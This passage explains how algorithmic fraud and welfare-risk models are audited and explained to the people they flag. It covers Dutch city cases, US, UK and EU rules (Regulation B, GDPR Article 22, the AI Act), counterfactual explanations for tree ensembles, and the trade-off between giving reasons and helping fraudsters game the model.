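Anyone could check that Amsterdam's model left out nationality and see how each of its 15 features changed the score, which helps when an official has to defend or remove a feature. But the curves don't show which nationalities tend to have which feature values, so reading all of them would not have revealed the 30% gap. The city found it by counting wrong alerts in each group. The retrained model was just as readable, but its problems with women and Dutch applicants appeared only in the pilot.

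The test used on Rotterdam's model would have found nothing in Amsterdam, because changing an attribute that isn't an input can't reveal a proxy for it. An auditor needs data on group membership and outcomes to find a proxy, even if the model is a single small tree.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals for eight demographic groupings. Lighthouse had to trust those totals. The city also couldn't recreate its original split between training and test cases, which it could have done if it had saved the case numbers in each set. The new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding would explain, but the conclusions held.

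### What bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and SR 11-7, the 2011 model risk guidance that auditors of US banks had used for 15 years. One of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

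The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators' advice roughly follows the order of an audit. Validation should normally begin before first use and continue after launch, and it should cover the model's design and compare its outputs with real outcomes. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the regulators suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models, so an auditor could use a ranking of features or an EBM trained on the same data. A bank that buys its fraud model may not receive the code or the training data, but the regulators still expect it to understand the model's design and check its results.

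The guidance excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, which include many of the hand-written rules that fraud teams use alongside a model. It also excludes generative AI. If a US bank used boosted trees to score customers and a language model to write up the reasons, the guidance would apply to the trees but not to the language model. The regulators leave controls on such tools to each bank, and the OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

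In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying models and ranking them by risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limits on models that perform badly. Banks may treat poor explainability as part of a model's complexity, which can lead to closer scrutiny of the model.

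Supervisors elsewhere are still working out how such rules fit AI. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. It discusses how to apply existing model risk guidance to AI models that are hard to explain, such as deep learning and large language models. It offers regulators options and doesn't bind banks. The Swiss regulator FINMA made explainability a key point for banks in December 2024, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*.

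### How the EU's AI Act classes fraud models

The AI Act places its strictest duties, including automatic record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put benefit fraud and financial fraud on different sides of that line:

| System | Classification in the draft |
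|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation | High-risk |
| Scores people's creditworthiness for loans | High-risk |
| Mainly detects financial fraud, such as forged documents in loan applications | Not high-risk as a credit-scoring system |
| Detects money laundering | Not high-risk, unless also linked to credit scoring |

The first row describes Amsterdam's model almost exactly. The system in the Commission's example is high-risk even though a human case handler makes the decision, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. Rotterdam's model, which ranked people who already received benefits, would probably be high-risk too, since the same heading includes reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits.

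The credit-scoring heading doesn't cover a bank's fraud model if the model's main purpose is detecting fraud, even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment. It also doesn't cover a retailer's order model, because that model doesn't assess creditworthiness. Life and health insurance have no exception for fraud detection. The law firm William Fry reads the draft to mean that a system for pricing these policies remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose.

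The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines won't be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The duties apply to these uses only from 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that launched a benefit fraud model in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules applied.

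The July regulation also makes one audit test easier. Testing whether a model wrongly flags people of one ethnic origin more often than others requires data on their ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The Act already let providers (developers) of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. A bank could therefore rely on it even if its fraud model isn't high-risk.

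## Giving reasons to the people a model flags

Lighthouse eventually got Rotterdam's model file and could score anyone with it. The welfare recipients whom the model selected had no such access. A flagged person usually learns only what the law or the organisation's own policy requires, and the legal duties depend mainly on what happened to the person:

| What happened | Main duty in the EU | Main duty in the US |
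|---|---|---|
| A bank declines a payment | Give the reason if possible, and say how to correct factual mistakes | Usually none for a single refusal at the point of sale |
| A lender refuses credit | Explain an automated assessment on request | Give the specific principal reasons |
| A bank closes an account | Give reasons for closing a basic account, with exceptions | Give reasons for closing a credit account, with exceptions |
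| An agency investigates a benefit claim | Give reasons for the decision that follows | Give reasons before stopping welfare payments |

The rule on declined payments comes from the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, which binds banks and other payment firms. A shop that rejects an order because of its own fraud score has no duty under the directive. Insurers' duties come mostly from national insurance law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required reasons to be given before welfare payments are stopped, but the case did not concern the choice of whom to investigate.

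### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. A customer can use this right to find a wrong address, whether or not a model was involved. Where Article 22 applies, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. A recital of the regulation gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise.

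Most fraud systems combine a score with some human judgement, so it matters where the automated decision begins. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a loan. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores could owe an explanation even though its client bank blocks the account.

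The retailer in the analyst studies automatically rejects orders that score above 617, without human review. Losing one online purchase may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing a bank account probably is. In the review band, the analysts approved most orders despite their raised scores, which suggests they didn't simply follow the model.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the phone company had refused her for poor credit.

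The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied. The person must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. For a profile like hers, the Court said a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome.

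These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22 from an early draft. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They have yet to settle a final text with the European Parliament, and until they do, the existing rules remain in force, according to the business group EACCNY. For consumer loans, a revised EU directive has also provided for a clear explanation and human review of automated creditworthiness assessments since November 2026.

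### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right leaves a gap when a person makes the final decision. Amsterdam's welfare model only chose which applications to investigate, and staff decided what to do next. Article 86 of the AI Act could cover such a case. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of a listed high-risk system. The person affected must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

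A feature attribution explains only part of why a claim was refused. The claimant also needs to know, for example, that the score triggered a home visit, that a caseworker then examined bank statements, and which finding led to the refusal. This information comes from the agency's records of what its staff did, not from the model.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where no other EU law already does. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only for people who have no such right under the GDPR. Article 86 also excludes many fraud models because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidelines place the handling of health insurance claims outside the high-risk category, along with car and home insurance. A patient whose insurer rejects a claim after a fraud alert would have to rely on the GDPR or national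 law for an explanation.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that July's amendment left the Act's general application date at 2 August 2026, except for provisions with dates of their own. The European Union didn't postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so a claimant probably can't use the article effectively before then.

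### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the US

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets a more precise standard for credit. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the system scored, that the lender may not leave out a principal reason, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

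The duty also covers some closures of existing credit accounts, but refusing to authorise a transaction at the point of sale generally doesn't count as adverse action. It does count if the refusal amounts to closing the account, worsening its terms for that customer alone, or denying a request for more credit. Customers usually have no right to reasons under Regulation B when their credit card is declined at a till, but they may have that right if the lender closes the card account because of a fraud score. Ordinary deposit accounts fall outside the regulation because they aren't credit.

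The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to algorithms in two circulars that it has since withdrawn. Circular 2022-03 stated that a model's complexity didn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against choosing the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the 2022 circular was withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules policy statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

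The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* by America's Credit Unions. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, because withdrawing the circulars doesn't repeal it. Borrowers' lawyers can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current view, but the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, argues that lawyers can still use such documents in litigation.

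### What a tree model can supply

A path through a small tree can meet these duties if someone puts it into plain language. "We refused the order because it came from a new device and was worth more than $500" is short and accurate. A list of the 1,700 answers behind a score from a 500-tree ensemble would fail the European test because it isn't concise.

Feature attributions fit Regulation B better. Its commentary describes two ways to choose the principal reasons from a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice can change the main reason:

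| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 18 |

When the comparison is with all applicants, income is the main reason, with a gap of 10 points against 5 for time in the job. When the comparison is with those who just passed, time in the job is the main reason, with a gap of 8 points against 2 for income. A firm makes the same choice of comparison group when it selects background cases for Shapley values.

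The commentary also favours interventional Shapley values over conditional ones. Conditional values can credit a feature that the model never uses, and a lender that gave that feature as a reason would be citing a factor its system didn't score.

A lender also has to give the correct reason for a fraud-related refusal. If the model raised the score because several applications came from the same device, "unable to verify income" would be the wrong reason, even if it's the closest entry on the lender's form.

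Attributions can't tell a refused customer whether waiting another month would help, but a counterfactual explanation can.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Suppose a retailer adds up the outputs of three small trees and rejects any order that scores 0.60 or more:

| Tree | Condition | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order over $500 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Account under 30 days old and order over $200 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
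| 3 | New device | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A $900 order from a new device on a 20-day-old account scores 0.80. If the order had been worth $500 or the account had been 30 days old, the score would have been 0.55 and the retailer would have accepted the order. A familiar device would have lowered the score only to 0.65.

To find the smallest change that would have avoided the flag, a program needs a common scale for dollars and days. It could divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among customers, say $400 for order value and 200 days for account age. Lowering the order value by $400 is then a change of 1.0, and making the account 10 days older is a change of 0.05, so the nearest counterfactual is "if your account had been 30 days old".

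The three trees use only four dividing points ($200, $500, 30 days, and new or familiar device), which split all possible orders into 12 groups. Every order in a group gets the same score. A program can therefore search each group that scores below 0.60 for the order nearest to the flagged one, then keep the nearest overall. This approach would not work for a real ensemble, because 60 features with nine thresholds each would produce 10⁶⁰ groups.

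*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) replaces the list of groups with an optimisation problem. The solver selects one leaf in each tree to minimise the distance from the original case. The selected leaves must together produce the desired decision, and some possible case must reach all of them. In the example, tree 1's leaf for orders over $500 and tree 2's leaf for orders of $200 or less would, with the new device, give an acceptable score of 0.55. The solver cannot combine them because no order fits both.

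Their formulation needs only one yes/no variable for each level of a tree, because a sequence of left and right turns identifies a leaf. An ensemble of 300 six-level trees can have 19,200 leaves but needs only 1,800 of these variables for its paths. The solver first allows fractional choices, which are easier to optimise and give a lower limit on the distance. If the limit for a set of choices is higher than the distance of the best solution found so far, the solver discards that set. When no sets remain, it has proved that no counterfactual is nearer than the best one found.

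Finding the smallest change is NP-complete for ensembles, so the solver could still be too slow on some models. In Parmentier and Vidal's experiments, however, it found exact answers within seconds, even for large ensembles. An approximate search might have stopped at the $500 order and given the customer a larger change than necessary.

### When the nearest change doesn't help

The nearest counterfactual, the most similar case that the model wouldn't flag, may be impossible or unrealistic. A benefit claimant can't change their age, and a customer can't go back and open an account a month earlier. Parmentier and Vidal let the user fix such features, allow them to move in only one direction, or link them so that, for example, a new account can't have years of purchases. They also add an isolation forest, a set of trees that separates cases using random tests. Unusual cases take fewer tests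 to separate, so the solver can reject any counterfactual that takes too few.

There may also be several good answers. In the example, the older account is nearest on the first scale. If the program measures each change as a percentage of the original value, the cheaper order is nearer, because $400 is 44% of $900 and ten days is 50% of 20 days. A firm could choose the scale that gives the less embarrassing answer. Showing several counterfactuals would make this harder but would also reveal more of the model.

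Advice can also go out of date, because the nearest counterfactual sits at a threshold and a small change in the model can invalidate it. If the retailer retrains the model and the limit moves from 30 days to 35, a customer who waits the ten days gets rejected again. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) tested how often counterfactuals for randomised ensembles stay valid after a different random training run on the same data. On most datasets, fewer than half of the ordinary ones did, and on data with many features the share fell as low as 20%.

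A safety margin helps but makes the advice more demanding. If the retailer required a counterfactual to score below 0.50 instead of 0.60, the customer would need a familiar device or a cheaper order as well as a ten-day wait. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a few months, but the same promise would be risky for a fraud team because it would commit the team to accepting orders that fit a published description.

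A more basic problem is that an honest customer flagged for fraud has nothing to change and needs to show that the suspicion is wrong, whereas a person refused a loan may want to know what to change. An explanation such as "If your account had been 30 days old, it would not have been flagged" is useful if the recorded opening date is wrong. If the date is right, the explanation only tells the customer how to avoid being flagged next time, and an invitation to send proof of identity would help more.

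### Reasons to withhold detail

Advice that tells a refused customer how to get a payment approved can also help a thief with a stolen card, just as a fraudster who knows about a $500 limit can split a large order. Each explained refusal reveals another threshold, and someone with many accounts could eventually rebuild much of the model.

Evidence from social programmes suggests that people exploit published rules. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied Colombia's poverty score, which determined access to benefits. After local officials learned the formula, the number of households scoring just inside the eligibility limit jumped. The score was based on facts that households reported and interviewers recorded, so it was easier to manipulate than a fraud score based on years of account history.

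Money-laundering law goes further and makes some disclosures illegal. EU rules forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion to the authorities, or that it is or may be analysing the customer's transactions for money laundering. The US Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to tell the people involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report. An explanation such as "we closed your account because money passed through it unusually fast" could reveal the suspicion even if it doesn't mention a report. The payment rules in the first table allow for such prohibitions.

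### Giving reasons without helping fraudsters

These arguments support limiting detail more than giving no reasons at all. Ordinary payment fraud usually involves no money-laundering report, and the tipping-off rules don't make every fraud score secret. Professional fraudsters can probe a system with small orders and see which fail. Withholding reasons slows fraudsters down, but it hurts honest customers more, because they usually have only one account and one attempt.

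A firm can often name the facts behind a flag without giving the thresholds. For example, it can tell a customer that the account is recent and the device is new, which lets the customer check the data, without revealing that "recent" means under 30 days. It is also safer to disclose features that are hard to fake. A thief who learns that an old account lowers the score must wait months to benefit, but one who learns the limit on order value can use it at once.

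For the most sensitive details, a third party can check the explanation. In the Austrian case, the credit agency argued that its formula was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that an organisation making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can accept evidence in confidence and give the customer only a summary.

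This protects the model, but the flagged person has to rely on someone else's interpretation. The reviewer also needs access to the model and enough skill to rerun the score.

An organisation can also give its reasons later. If an agency investigates someone and finds nothing, it can tell them afterwards that a model selected them and which facts mattered most. They can then correct their records before the next round of selection. This works badly when the organisation acts first, for example by freezing an account or stopping a benefit, because the person may run out of money before the explanation arrives.

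Courts don't always accept the gaming argument. The Dutch government defended the secrecy of SyRI, a system that linked public records to find possible welfare and tax fraud, partly by arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to its indicators. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, largely because outsiders couldn't verify how the system worked.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

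In a larger Dutch case, the tax authority began using a model in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. Staff manually reviewed the riskiest ones. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority told neither the reviewers nor the families why an application had scored high.

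The manual review therefore gave little protection. An official who saw only a high score couldn't tell whether it came from an inconsistent income figure or a foreign passport, and so couldn't discount the passport. A basic attribution would have shown nationality, at least when it was among the strongest features. A counterfactual that changed only nationality would have shown how much it affected each score.

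Families knew even less. The authority stopped benefits and demanded repayment, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros, often without telling parents what they had done wrong. Small errors, such as a missing signature, could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out, so they couldn't tell which document was missing or which fact to dispute. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

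The model caused only part of this. The authority, backed for years by the highest administrative court, read the law as requiring parents to repay everything if part of a claim was wrong. It also targeted some families for using a particular childminding agency, which it could do without a risk score. Better explanations of the model would not have changed the repayment rule, but they could have exposed the use of nationality sooner and given parents something specific to contest.

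### How people respond to explanations

Experiments with ordinary people mostly measure understanding and attitudes, and they don't involve fraud. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who saw counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who saw none, but no better than those who saw ordinary causal explanations. They were more satisfied with the counterfactuals, though, and trusted them more. People also found yes/no and other categorical features easier to understand than numerical ones, which suggests that "new device" is a clearer reason to give than "account age under 30 days".

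Whether people see a decision as fair depends on more than the explanation. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested a loan scenario with 267 participants in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They found that explanations made people feel better informed and that a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but they found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Binns and colleagues (2018) compared several styles of explanation in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* and found that the style affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw more than one style.

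Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, came closer to a real decision by studying students in an online course that adjusted their grades with an algorithm. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how it worked. When the explanation also gave details of their own grades, trust fell again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all conditions. A refused customer resembles the disappointed student, so a short account of the procedure may help more than a full list of feature contributions.

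An explanation that makes people more likely to accept a decision isn't necessarily good for them. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as real ones. If a refusal letter persuades a wrongly flagged customer that the decision was fair, the customer may not appeal, and the firm will get fewer complaints without having corrected its mistakes.

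A firm could test for this by randomly assigning two versions of its refusal letter and comparing the outcomes of appeals. Suppose each version goes to 1,000 people, 400 of them honest. With the vague letter, 40 honest people and 10 fraudsters get the refusal reversed. With the specific letter, 100 honest people and 16 fraudsters do. The firm can then weigh the 60 additional honest customers against the six additional fraudsters. Satisfaction scores alone would not measure either difference. The firm would also have to investigate a random sample of unchallenged refusals to estimate how many honest people never appeal.
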